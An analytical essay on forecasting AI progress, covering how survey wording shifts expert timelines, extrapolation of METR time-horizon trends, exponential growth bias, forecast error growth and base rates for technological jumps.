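Surveys of AI researchers ask mostly about dates, and the answers also depend on the wording. AI Impacts, the group behind the histories of chess and Go programs, has asked when a milestone will arrive in two ways. Some respondents give the year by which the milestone is 10, 50 or 90 per cent likely to have happened. Others give the probability that it will have happened within a stated number of years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the group's 2016 survey, which used periods of 10, 25 and 50 years.

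Both forms ask for points on the same curve, so a consistent person would give matching answers. But the 2016 survey found differences between the two forms in every forecasting question. People forecast AI sooner when they name the date themselves. Katja Grace, who led the survey, gave an example in a blog post. Respondents asked for the year by which machines would have a 50 per cent chance of outperforming humans gave a median of 40 years ahead, while those asked for the chance of this happening within 40 years gave a median of 30 per cent.

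The form of the question can even affect whether opinion appears to have changed. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compared the answers a panel of researchers gave in 2016 and 2019. Among those given fixed years, the difference had a p-value of 0.03, which means a shift at least that large would be fairly unlikely if opinion had stayed the same. Among those given fixed probabilities, the p-value was 0.86, so there was no sign of change.

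The difference between forecasts for tasks and for occupations is much larger. AI Impacts asks some respondents when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others when every occupation will be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do it better and more cheaply. Both questions are about feasibility, not adoption. The table shows the dates by which the combined forecasts gave each outcome a 50 per cent chance.

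| Survey | Every task | All occupations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 (45 years ahead) | 2138 (122 years ahead) | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better than people should be able to do every job, and the forecast date for occupations should be no later than the one for tasks. In the 2023 survey it was 69 years later. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the survey, calls the difference surprising. The difference is also much larger than the effect of news, since the date for tasks became 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out.

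The order of the questions may be partly responsible. The 774 respondents in the occupations group estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers before they gave a date for all jobs. If recall is selective, someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work will have many reasons in mind why a machine couldn't do that. The phrase "every task" brings no particular person to mind, and an AI researcher may think of the tasks in benchmarks. Respondents may also feel that a job is more than its tasks, although the survey instructions were to ignore cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Nobody has shown which explanation is right.

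To get a single date, analysts also have to fit a curve to each person's three answers and combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement. News reports rarely mention any of this. The headline of the PYMNTS article *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* gives the date for tasks but not the one for occupations. The article also presents the survey as new because a journal had just published it, although the researchers had answered in 2023.

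The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports more recent answers, from April and May 2026, to a differently worded question. The median year for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. These dates are close to the 2047 from AI Impacts, but the institute defined AGI only by occupations that are mainly non-physical. The dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance. A reader who missed this condition would think the experts more confident than they were. For a single forecaster who gave both of the experts' median answers, the overall chance of AGI would reach 50 per cent only when the conditional chance reached 62.5 per cent (0.5 ÷ 0.8), which must be later than 2050.

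### A slow scenario with nothing below it

The institute's 2026 answers come from its monthly survey of a panel of AI scientists, economists, people in industry and strong forecasters. The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025), led to a dispute about a question whose lowest option already assumed progress. Panellists could choose only among descriptions of AI at the end of 2030 under slow, moderate and rapid progress.

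In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student, plans and books a week's family holiday, and produces songs that listeners rate as highly as a major label's. Household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help. The scenario describes what AI can do at reasonable cost, whether or not anyone uses it.

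Yarrow, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* that the survey's "slow" scenario amounts to AGI or something close to it. A panellist who expected AI to stagnate had no suitable option. Worse, calling so much progress "slow" could suggest to the other panellists that they should expect at least that much. Yarrow wanted the lowest scenario to describe little or no progress.

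One of the report's authors, who stressed that he was not giving the institute's official position, replied that panellists had to choose the *best matching* scenario, so anyone who expected less than slow progress could still choose "slow". He said that adding scenarios would lengthen the survey, which lowers the quality of answers, and that other LEAP questions covered the full range. Some panellists had complained that the slow scenario had already happened. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, also thought most of that scenario was close to what AI could do in 2025, but he conceded that an option for progress below all three scenarios might have been better.

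They disagreed partly because the scenario combines small advances with large ones. In the month after the post, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at nearly five hours. Eight hours is less than one doubling from that, so the slow scenario assumed little progress on software, at least if freelance jobs resemble METR's tasks. It may have assumed a lot of progress on robots. Yarrow notes that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, who tend to expect fast progress, did not expect comparable household robots until mid-2032. Two panellists could therefore agree about the future and still disagree about whether "slow" meant no progress. "AGI or something close to it" was an exaggeration, but the complaint about the missing option is valid. Asking for the "best matching" scenario lets a pessimist answer, but the descriptions can still act as anchors, and the results mix people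 who expected the slow scenario with any who expected much less.

A separate mistake concerned what the percentages meant. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress and a 28 per cent chance of slow progress. Panellists had in fact predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. Suppose Anna is sure that 30 per cent will choose "slow" and 70 per cent "moderate", while Ben thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that everyone will choose "slow" and a 70 per cent chance that nobody will. Both can answer 30 for "slow", although Anna is certain that "slow" will lose the vote. One of the panel's forecasters admitted misreading the results in this way. The institute corrected the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The announcement now says that the average expert expects 23 per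 cent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

The 28 per cent can't be used as the probability that AI will progress slowly, or as evidence against someone who expects stagnation, because stagnation was not among the options. The answers still contain some information. Panellists expected about half of the votes to go to the moderate scenario, but they could have assigned nearly all of them to "slow" if they had found even that scenario far-fetched. Tereick took the actual split as a sign that most panellists didn't think the slow scenario was wildly wrong as a minimum. Yarrow replied that answers to one version of a question can't show how people would have answered another. The AI Impacts surveys support this, because the answers about tasks did not indicate what people would say about occupations. The flaw doesn't affect LEAP's many questions about dated, measurable outcomes, which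 have to be judged on their own wording and, once the dates have passed, on the accuracy of the forecasts.

### What survey designers can do

A simple precaution is to ask for an estimate before showing any data. In its 2022 tournament, the institute collected private forecasts first and let participants argue afterwards, which made it possible to measure how far they changed their minds. According to Rodriguez and Harris's interview, the AI experts' figure for extinction caused by AI fell from 6 to 3 per cent and the superforecasters' from 0.5 to 0.38, although Karger warns that news during the tournament may have contributed. But people who have given a first estimate can still be swayed by what they see next. The college graduates had already given percentages when they saw the list of rare events, and most of them abandoned those figures. For a question about AI scores, a survey could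 first ask what respondents think the best score is now and what they expect next year, then show the measured score and invite a revision. The designers could then tell whether a low forecast reflected an expectation of slow progress or an outdated idea of the current best score.

Asking the question in two forms has better support. In their 1974 paper, Tversky and Kahneman compared the same two forms that AI Impacts uses, with 24 facts such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. One group chose values so that, in their view, the truth had only a 10 per cent chance of lying beyond them, but it did so 24 per cent of the time. Another group was given those values and estimated the probability at 34 per cent on average, when the right figure was 26. The first group was overconfident and the second too cautious, but the midpoint of 10 and 34 per cent, 22, was close to the truth. This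 partly supports AI Impacts' practice of averaging the two forms, though distances between cities are not forecasts of AI. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about whether AI could have experiences, also gave each respondent one form or the other. Averaging makes less sense for the questions about tasks and occupations, which may mean different things to respondents, so it's better to publish both dates.

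Designers can also randomise the numbers they show. They can ask half the respondents to consider first whether a score will pass 60 per cent, and the other half whether it will pass 90, then compare the two groups' estimates. In an invented example, medians of 70 and 79 would mean that 9 of the 30 points between the anchors, or 30 per cent, had carried over to the estimates. The institute's shortened list of rare events was a test of this kind, and it exposed respondents who were just picking the lowest number. Each respondent still sees an anchor, but readers can use the comparison to judge how far to trust the result. The LEAP author said that the panel was running such tests on its own questions and would publish more about them.

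Asking for a full range addresses insufficient adjustment. Epley and Gilovich's participants stopped adjusting near the closer end of the range they thought plausible, so a forecaster who also has to state the far end may notice how much further the estimate could move. If the question uses scenarios, a full range includes one in which little changes, and the forecaster gives a probability for each. But the ranges people give are usually too narrow. Tversky and Kahneman report that when people set limits that should have contained the truth 98 per cent of the time, it fell outside them in about 30 per cent of cases.

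## Projecting from the present level

A forecaster who has a dated measurement and a clearly worded question still has to project a future value from today's. Most forecasts follow one of three simple rules, even when the forecaster never writes down a formula. Here x(t) is today's value and h is how far ahead the forecast reaches.

- No change: x(t + h) = x(t)
- Constant gain: x(t + h) = x(t) + bh, where b is the amount gained in each unit of time
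- Constant growth: x(t + h) = x(t) · 2^(h/d), where d is the doubling time

Suppose a battery's capacity rose from 100 to 110 units last year. Next year's forecast is 110 if capacity stays the same, 120 if it gains another 10 units, and 121 if it grows by another 10%. The last two are too close for next year's result to show whether the gain or the growth rate was constant. For thirty years ahead, the same three rules give 110, 410 and about 1,900. The choice of rule hardly matters for a short forecast but determines a long one, and a short record often doesn't contain enough data to choose between the rules.

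### Scales on which progress is steady

If a quantity doubles every year, its logarithm rises by the same amount every year. A forecaster can therefore extend a straight line for constant percentage growth as well as for constant gains, as long as they find a scale on which the past steps were about equal.

Test scores can't exceed 100 per cent, so projecting them requires a different scale. If the best score on a test rises from 20 to 50 per cent in a year, a constant gain of 30 points gives 80 per cent next year and an impossible 110 the year after. A constant growth rate, multiplying by 2.5 each year, gives 125 per cent next year. The usual remedy is to convert each score p into odds, p ÷ (1 − p), which have no upper limit. In this example, the odds rose from 0.25 to 1. If they continue to quadruple every year, they reach 4 and then 16, which correspond to scores of 80 and 94 per cent.

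On this scale, going from 94 to 98.5 per cent is as big a step as going from 50 to 80. Although the score rises by only 4.5 points, failures fall by three quarters, from 6 per cent to 1.5. The method assumes that a perfect system would score 100. If 5 per cent of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect system would score about 95, and the forecaster should use that as the cap.

METR's time horizons have no upper limit, so the choice is mainly between projecting them in minutes and projecting them in doublings. When METR compared curves for the models released from early 2019 to March 2025, an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line. But doublings may not be equal steps in difficulty. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a person needs makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time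 horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and let the data determine this relationship instead. They found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Anyone who fitted a trend in early 2025 was partly using data from this easy stretch, and could reasonably have expected slower progress beyond it. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential so far. They also estimated each system's ability from all of its results, without converting it into human time. Once rescaled, these estimates almost matched METR's curve. So doublings seem to be a reasonable unit over the whole range, but a poor one for comparing two particular systems with horizons of a few minutes.

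### A forecast from February 2025

In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates of models' time horizons, based on a larger set of tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, has an estimated horizon of 60 minutes at 50 per cent success. Claude Opus 4.5 came out 273 days later, so we can use the two models to test how well someone could have forecast the later horizon from the earlier one.

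The no-change forecast is 60 minutes. A constant-gain forecast also needs an earlier point, such as GPT-4 from March 2023, which had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. The horizon grew by 56.5 minutes in the 713 days between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or 0.079 minutes a day. At that rate, another 273 days add about 22 minutes, so the forecast is 82 minutes.

A constant-growth forecast can use the doubling time that Kwa, West and colleagues had just published in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons of models released since 2019 and found that the horizon doubled every 212 days, with a 95 per cent interval of 171 to 249. The 80 per cent horizon doubled every 213 days. With the 212-day doubling time, the forecast is 60 × 2^(273/212), or about 146 minutes.

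| Rule | Forecast (minutes) | Measured value ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 60 | 5.3 |
| Constant gain since GPT-4 | 82 | 3.9 |
| Constant growth, doubling every 212 days | 146 | 2.2 |
| Measured for Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 (interval 170 to 729) | |

All three forecasts were too low, and the one closest to the present level was the least accurate. The constant-growth forecast's use of six years of data, compared with two points for the straight line, doesn't explain the gap between them. A constant doubling time fitted to the same two points gives 178 minutes, more than twice the straight line's 82.

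The forecast was too low by a factor of two even though its doubling time came from real data, and most of the error appeared early. The trend implied a horizon of 71 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released 51 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but METR measured 121 minutes. When GPT-5 was released in August, the trend was too low by a factor of 2.1, and the gap had barely grown by November. Either progress jumped in the spring of 2025, or the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was low. The interval for that estimate runs from 32 to 106 minutes, so we can't tell from the table which explanation is right.

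Kwa and colleagues also noticed that time horizons doubled every 104 days among 2024 models alone. Extrapolating that rate would have given 370 minutes, the closest forecast of all. They warned against extrapolating from so short a period, which was sensible with so few models. A forecaster who always trusted the latest few results would do badly whenever a burst of progress ended.

By January 2026 the choice of period mattered even more. METR gave three doubling times, depending on how far back the data went. The table applies each to Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes.

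| Models counted | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17-fold | 93 hours |

Three people who all expect "the exponential trend" to continue can thus disagree by a factor of nearly five after one year.

### How solid the measurements are

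METR's figures are estimates, and it has since revised some of them. METR (2026) announced in March that it had corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. An unnecessary penalty had made every curve of success against task length too shallow, and removing it cut the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. A 20 per cent cut would lower Claude Opus 4.5's horizon from 320 to 256 minutes, and the constant-growth forecast would then be too low by a factor of 1.8 instead of 2.2. If the interval shrank in proportion, it would start at 136 minutes and include the forecast of 146. The ranking of the three rules would stay the same.

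Changing the tasks had larger effects on some models. On the new set, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the original GPT-4's fell by 35 per cent, from 5.4 minutes. Raising the recent points and lowering the old ones makes the trend steeper, which partly explains why the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 without any new progress in AI.

The data are weakest for long tasks. METR puts 31 of the 228 tasks at eight hours or more for a person, but it had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. No task is longer than about 30 hours. Task length is supposed to measure progress, but by METR's analysis only 80 per cent of its estimated lengths are within a factor of four of the true length.

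The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a corrected time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, but only 7 hours 11 minutes when METR excluded publicly available tasks. A handful of research-engineering tasks caused nearly all of the difference. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them, and METR suspects that the model is good at tasks of that kind. METR also recalculated the horizon as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's results, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, because occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50 per cent at a longer task length.

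The tasks also come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer ones for 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear goals or the need to coordinate with others. The average was 3.2 out of 16, and they thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at about the same pace as on the less messy ones. This gives forecasters some support for projecting the trend, but not for judging what a system with a ten-hour horizon could do in a real job.

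### Exponential growth bias

Nearly everyone extrapolates by eye rather than with a formula, and they usually guess too low when a series grows by a constant percentage. Psychologists call this underestimation exponential growth bias.

In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed that people underestimate exponential growth. They asked participants to continue rising series, such as an index of pollution, presented as numbers or graphs. It was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. The faster the series grew, the larger the error, and neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with growing quantities improved the answers.

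*Unaware or Unaccepting* (Meikle 2018), a dissertation on the bias and AI, gives an example of why intuition fails. Suppose a disease infects one person on the first day and the number of cases doubles daily. After 27 days it has infected less than 1 per cent of the world's 7.5 billion people, and seven days later it has infected everyone. An observer who judged by the first 27 days would see little sign of this, because more than 99 per cent of people were still uninfected.

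Later studies found the bias in people's handling of money. In 2009 the economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman showed that it can explain why people underestimate both the interest rate on a loan and the future value of an investment. Households with a stronger bias borrowed more and saved less, even after the researchers allowed for many other differences. In experiments by Craig McKenzie and Michael Liersch (2011), most participants expected retirement savings to grow in a straight line, so they greatly underestimated the cost of starting late. Someone who saves £200 a month at 6 per cent interest, compounded monthly, has about £398,000 after 40 years but only £92,000 after 20. Starting 20 years late therefore reduces the final sum by more than three-quarters, when a straight line would suggest half. Showing people how savings grow made them keener to save, so an intervention helped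 here, unlike in the pollution experiments.

Nathan Meikle and Bryan Bonner applied the idea to AI in a 2024 paper. They ran two experiments with several hundred people in the United States, according to the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*. Participants underestimated what AI can do. They also rejected unwelcome consequences of rapid progress, even when those consequences followed from a growth rate they had predicted themselves. Meikle attributes this to motivated reasoning, the tendency to believe what one wants to be true.

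The result about consequences is better evidence than the result about capabilities. The pollution task has a correct answer because the experimenters chose the series. Nobody knows the correct answer for AI in twenty years, so we can call a low forecast a mistake only if we assume that exponential growth will last that long. But someone who predicts a growth rate and then denies what it implies is inconsistent however AI develops.

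The university's article also inadvertently understates exponential growth. It quotes Meikle as asking whether you would rather have a billion dollars or a penny doubled 64 times, which he says comes to more than 184 billion dollars. The correct figure is about 184 quadrillion dollars, a million times as much.

### Do experts have the same bias?

Such a slip suggests that expertise doesn't protect people from this mistake when they speak off the cuff. But experts sometimes do the calculation. Meikle's dissertation describes the biochemists who planned in 1990 to read the human genome in 15 years, although they had read only a ten-thousandth of it in the previous year. At a constant pace, the work would have taken thousands of years. They expected computing speed to grow exponentially, and they finished in 13 years. If the yearly output doubles each year from a ten-thousandth, the total reaches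 the whole genome in just over 13 years.

In the example from METR's table, the published trend was too low because the pace after February 2025 was faster than the average since 2019. Exponential growth bias can't explain this error, because Kwa and colleagues assumed exponential growth from the start. Teaching people about compound interest would therefore not correct it.

Other expert errors are harder to classify. Meikle quotes a 2013 textbook on judgement and decision making that opens by calling tasks like face recognition far beyond even the most powerful computers. Two years later a program beat people in an image-recognition contest. The textbook's writers may have underestimated the speed of progress, but their claim was about the present, so perhaps they just had an outdated idea of what computers could do.

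The bias could plausibly appear in expert surveys, since respondents answer dozens of questions quickly and usually without drawing a graph. But an expert who gives a low forecast may instead have good reasons to expect growth to slow. A survey could distinguish the two cases by asking for the growth rate and the future level in separate questions, then checking whether the answers match. For example, an expert who expects a one-hour horizon to double every six months for three years should forecast 64 hours, so an answer of ten hours would be an arithmetic mistake. The same answer could be consistent if the expert expected each doubling to take longer than the last.

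### The case for caution

Forecasting researchers have long advised people to be conservative. J. Scott Armstrong, Kesten Green and Andreas Graefe made this their "golden rule" in a 2015 article and derived 28 guidelines from it. They found 105 papers with relevant comparisons, and 102 of them supported the guidelines. Ignoring a single guideline increased forecast errors by more than 40% on average.

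Armstrong and his co-authors call a forecast conservative if it is consistent with everything known about the present and the past. Such a forecast can be far from today's value. If a quantity has doubled every seven months for six years, that trend is part of what we know about it, and a no-change forecast ignores it. But Armstrong and his co-authors are sceptical of projecting a trend unchanged, and advise moderating it when the series is unstable, when the recent and long-term trends point in different directions, when known causes work against it, or when the forecast covers a longer period than the historical record.

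The standard way to moderate a trend is damping, which makes its growth fade over time. Suppose a forecaster in February 2025 expected the growth rate of METR's horizons to shrink by a tenth every month. With a doubling time of about seven months, the undamped trend gives 146 minutes after nine months and the damped one gives 104. The damped forecast never exceeds 146 minutes, because the shrinking monthly steps add up to just nine months of the original growth. Even this seemingly mild damping is therefore a strong prediction that progress will nearly stop. It would have made the forecast worse in this case, but damping protects against large errors if a trend slows, and forecasters should expect it to reduce accuracy somewhat when the trend continues.

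Even a smooth exponential trend can bend. The clock speed of desktop processors rose about fiftyfold from the early 1990s to the early 2000s, then stalled at a few gigahertz because faster chips ran too hot. The number of transistors per chip had also grown exponentially, and it kept rising after clock speed stalled. Someone who projected both trends just before the stall would have been right about transistor counts for another decade or more but wrong about clock speed almost at once.

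AI has had a similar case. Kwa and colleagues cite a finding by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez that the computation used to train the largest AI systems doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. Six more years at that pace would have multiplied it about 2.4 million times. At unchanged prices, a training run that cost $1 million in 2018 would have cost $2.4 trillion in 2024. A forecaster could have known in 2018 that the growth had to slow down, because no one would pay that much. No calculation this simple rules out another few doublings of METR's horizon, which is measured in human working time rather than money. But the computation needed to reach a longer horizon does cost money, so the same constraint may still apply indirectly.

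### How error grows with distance

Forecasts become less accurate the further a trend is projected, even if the trend itself never changes. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used the cost records of 53 technologies to work out how much the accuracy falls. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, which means that in every period it moves by a fixed amount (the drift) plus a random shock.

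A forecaster faces two sources of error. The shocks in the h periods ahead are unknown, and if each has variance K² and they are independent, together they have variance hK². The forecaster also has to estimate the drift from m past periods. That estimate has variance K²/m, and because the forecast uses it h times over, its contribution is h²K²/m. Adding the two gives:

variance of the forecast error = K² × (h + h²/m)

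The first term dominates for short forecasts and the second for long ones. They are equal when the forecast extends as far ahead as the record goes back (h = m). An invented example has a ten-year record and shocks of half a doubling a year.

| Years ahead | h + h²/m | Typical error in doublings | The same error as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 20 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
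| 20 | 60 | 3.9 | 15 |

"Typical" here means one standard deviation, so about a third of the errors would be larger. A forecast twenty years ahead could easily be fifteen times too high or too low, even if the forecaster had the right model and ten years of good data.

Real shocks are not quite independent. A good year tends to follow a good year, so errors add up faster than in the table, and Farmer and Lafond allow for this. They tested the approach by hindcasting, which means forecasting from the data available at a past date and comparing the forecast with what happened. After they adjusted for each technology's volatility, the errors followed the same distribution across very different technologies and forecast lengths. This is encouraging evidence that the error bars are realistic, though technologies with long cost records may be mostly those that kept improving.

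A different rule won't necessarily do better. The main alternative to projecting costs over time is Wright's law, in which costs fall by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two methods and finds that their errors were similar in size and direction in the great majority of cases. An earlier comparison, quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), found Wright's law slightly more accurate. It also found that the logarithmic error grew with the square of the forecast distance, so looking twice as far ahead made that error four times as large.

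Kwa and colleagues projected that AI would reach a time horizon of one working month, 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. They had about six years of data and were forecasting four to six years ahead, so uncertainty about the drift mattered almost as much as all the future shocks. The projected date is already much earlier. Extrapolating from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes with a doubling time of 212 days gives mid-2029, while starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes and using the doubling time since 2023 gives September 2027.

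### Has the curve already bent?

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) is the most direct challenge to the trend. It fits an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). An S-curve looks exponential at first, is steepest at its turning point, and then levels off. METR had said that such a fit would put the turning point far in the future, but the paper places it at 6 June 2025.

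Ge and colleagues' S-curve fitted the data much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But they measured those errors in minutes, whereas METR had fitted its curve to logarithms. Measured in minutes, the error depends almost entirely on the latest models. Missing a 173-minute horizon by a fifth adds about 48 times as much squared error as guessing 10 minutes for a 5-minute one. The S-curve also has one more adjustable number than the exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested the curve only on the data used to fit it. They describe continued exponential growth as plausible, and wanted to show how fragile forecasts of it are.

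A fairer test is to fit each curve to the models released before some date and check it against later ones. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, applies this test to METR's trend. The S-curve is easy to test this way because it levels off at exactly twice its height at the turning point. METR's original figures were 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 for Grok 4, released in July. This puts the height at the turning point in early June at about 100 minutes, which implies a ceiling of around 200.

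METR's original estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, 289 minutes in December 2025, was well above that ceiling, but its interval began at 110 minutes, so it was weak evidence on its own. Two weeks after the paper appeared, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose corrected horizon is 719 minutes. METR's newer tasks lengthen some horizons, and if they raised the ceiling as much as they raised GPT-5's horizon, it would be about 310 minutes. The standard estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is more than twice that. Only METR's most pessimistic analysis, which leaves out the public tasks and adjusts for errors in task lengths, lowers the estimate to slightly over five hours, roughly level with the raised ceiling. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. These results make the single S-curve with a turning point in June 2025 look wrong.

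The original exponential failed the same check. With a doubling time of 212 days, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes would have grown to 186 minutes by February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 came out. That is even lower than the S-curve's ceiling. The new measurements were evidence against both levelling off and the pace that METR had published a year earlier.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) treated the episode as a case of "exponential blindness". It said that OpenAI and Anthropic had debunked the paper by Ge and colleagues in real time by releasing new models the day it came out. The new models did count against the paper, but "in real time" exaggerates the speed, since METR didn't publish horizons for them until 20 February. The charge of exponential blindness is also unfair, because Ge and colleagues understood exponential growth and were asking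 whether it had ended, which extrapolation can't answer.

METR replies in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a logistic curve fits poorly because there is no sign of a slowdown, and that when only the early part of an S-curve is available, small changes in the data produce very different ceilings. This sensitivity is a good reason to distrust the date of 6 June 2025, and an equally good reason not to use such fits to rule out a nearby ceiling. It therefore supports Ge and colleagues' more modest claim that the data alone are not enough to decide.

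Ge and colleagues have a second model, which has held up better. It separates the base model, which improves with more data and greater size, from the training that teaches a model to reason step by step, and multiplies their effects. Each follows its own S-curve, with a turning point in November 2024 for the base model and June 2026 for reasoning training. They also prove that multiplying several S-curves with staggered turning points gives rapid growth until the last one turns, followed by a plateau. As one technology levels off, the next takes off, so the combined growth looks like a single smooth trend. If so, the smooth growth of the past six years is no evidence that growth will continue, because it depended on a new breakthrough arriving each time.

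Someone who extends the trend can accept all of this. If breakthroughs have arrived regularly, the past growth rate already includes them, and extending it means predicting that they will keep arriving at about the same rate. Ge and colleagues agree that breakthroughs have been common in the past decade and leave the question of the next one to people who know the field. So the disagreement is mainly about whether something as important as reasoning will arrive in time.

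The second model departs from METR's trend only from about 3 July 2026, so the measurements up to May don't test it. METR regards values above 16 hours as unreliable with its present tasks, and its series stops with Claude Mythos Preview. Other data also end too early. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the same method to a benchmark of machine-learning problems and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, with no levelling off by February 2026. However, the latest AI model it covers is Claude Opus 4.6, and a language model estimated the human working times. To find out whether growth slowed after July, researchers would need tasks that take people weeks and enough people willing to be timed doing them.

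## Choosing past cases and turning them into a probability

Forecasters need past measurements to extend a trend. AGI has never arrived before, so some forecasters instead count past events that resemble its arrival. Flyvbjerg could count similar cases for motorways because he had records of 172 finished roads. A forecaster of AGI must first decide what it resembles, then turn a handful of loosely similar cases into a probability.

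### One event, many classes

The reference class problem is that every event belongs to many classes, and an outcome that is common in one may be rare in another. In *Multitudinous outside views* (2020), the superforecaster David Manheim asks how long Kim Jong Un, North Korea's leader, will live. Male life expectancy there is 68. Kim's father reached 70 and his grandfather 82, but his brother died at 46. A political scientist might prefer to count dictators of small countries, or dictators of small nuclear powers who know that rebels killed Libya's Muammar Gaddafi after he gave up his nuclear programme. That last class fits Kim best, but he is its only member. A closer fit usually means fewer cases, so a forecaster has to give up some similarity to get enough cases for an estimate.

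Manheim argues that people can't choose a reference class without some model of what causes the outcome. Tesla's shares cost $1,800 when he wrote, but had traded between $200 and $1,000 for 90 per cent of the previous year. Those past prices are a poor reference class for the price six months later. If share prices move in random steps, the sizes of past steps are more useful. When Manheim forecast share prices, he used the range of outcomes implied by the market in options (contracts to buy or sell shares later at a set price). By his own account, he easily beat superforecasters who had built models from historical data.

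Manheim guesses that, for AI, the economist Robin Hanson would choose the class of supposedly game-changing technologies that had not yet attracted much investment. Yudkowsky might choose the evolution of intelligence, sped up to match the recent pace of computers. The first comparison suggests that AI will probably disappoint, and the second suggests that it will soon overtake us. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that prominent debates about AI's future are mostly philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, not about the technology itself. That seems right about Hanson and Yudkowsky as Manheim portrays them. But some claims about the history of technology can be checked, including how often progress has suddenly jumped.

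### How often technologies jump ahead

AI Impacts ran its *Discontinuous progress investigation* to find out how common such jumps are, as a baseline that forecasters could adjust for evidence about AI. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the results for 37 trends (38 in its summary), from the height of buildings to the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The researchers extended each past trend as a straight line or an exponential curve and worked out how many years of ordinary progress each new record had added at once.

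Ten events clearly added more than a century's worth of progress. For example, explosives took roughly a thousand years to go from about half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, and then the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. Another of the ten was the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which carried short messages within hours in 1858, while the fastest ships took over a week.

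These data give several base rates for large jumps:

- 32 per cent of the trends had at least one. This is at best an upper limit for technology in general, because the researchers had selected trends in which they suspected a jump.
- A trend had 0.001 jumps a year on average.
- 1.4 per cent of new data points were jumps.
- 14 per cent of all progress came from jumps.

Suppose a forecaster wants the chance that some measure of AI will jump in the next ten years. At a rate of 0.001 jumps a year, the chance is 1 per cent. If the measure gets ten new data points in that time, a rate of 0.014 jumps per data point gives 1 − 0.986¹⁰, or about 13 per cent. Both rates come from the same study, which gives no basis for choosing between years and data points.

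The forecaster could also narrow the class. When Grace included smaller and less certain jumps, features of products, such as the size of ships or the firing rate of guns, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. A benchmark score could count as either a product feature or a scientific measurement. The only two AI trends in the study, chess and ImageNet, had no substantial jumps, but two trends are too few to form a class.

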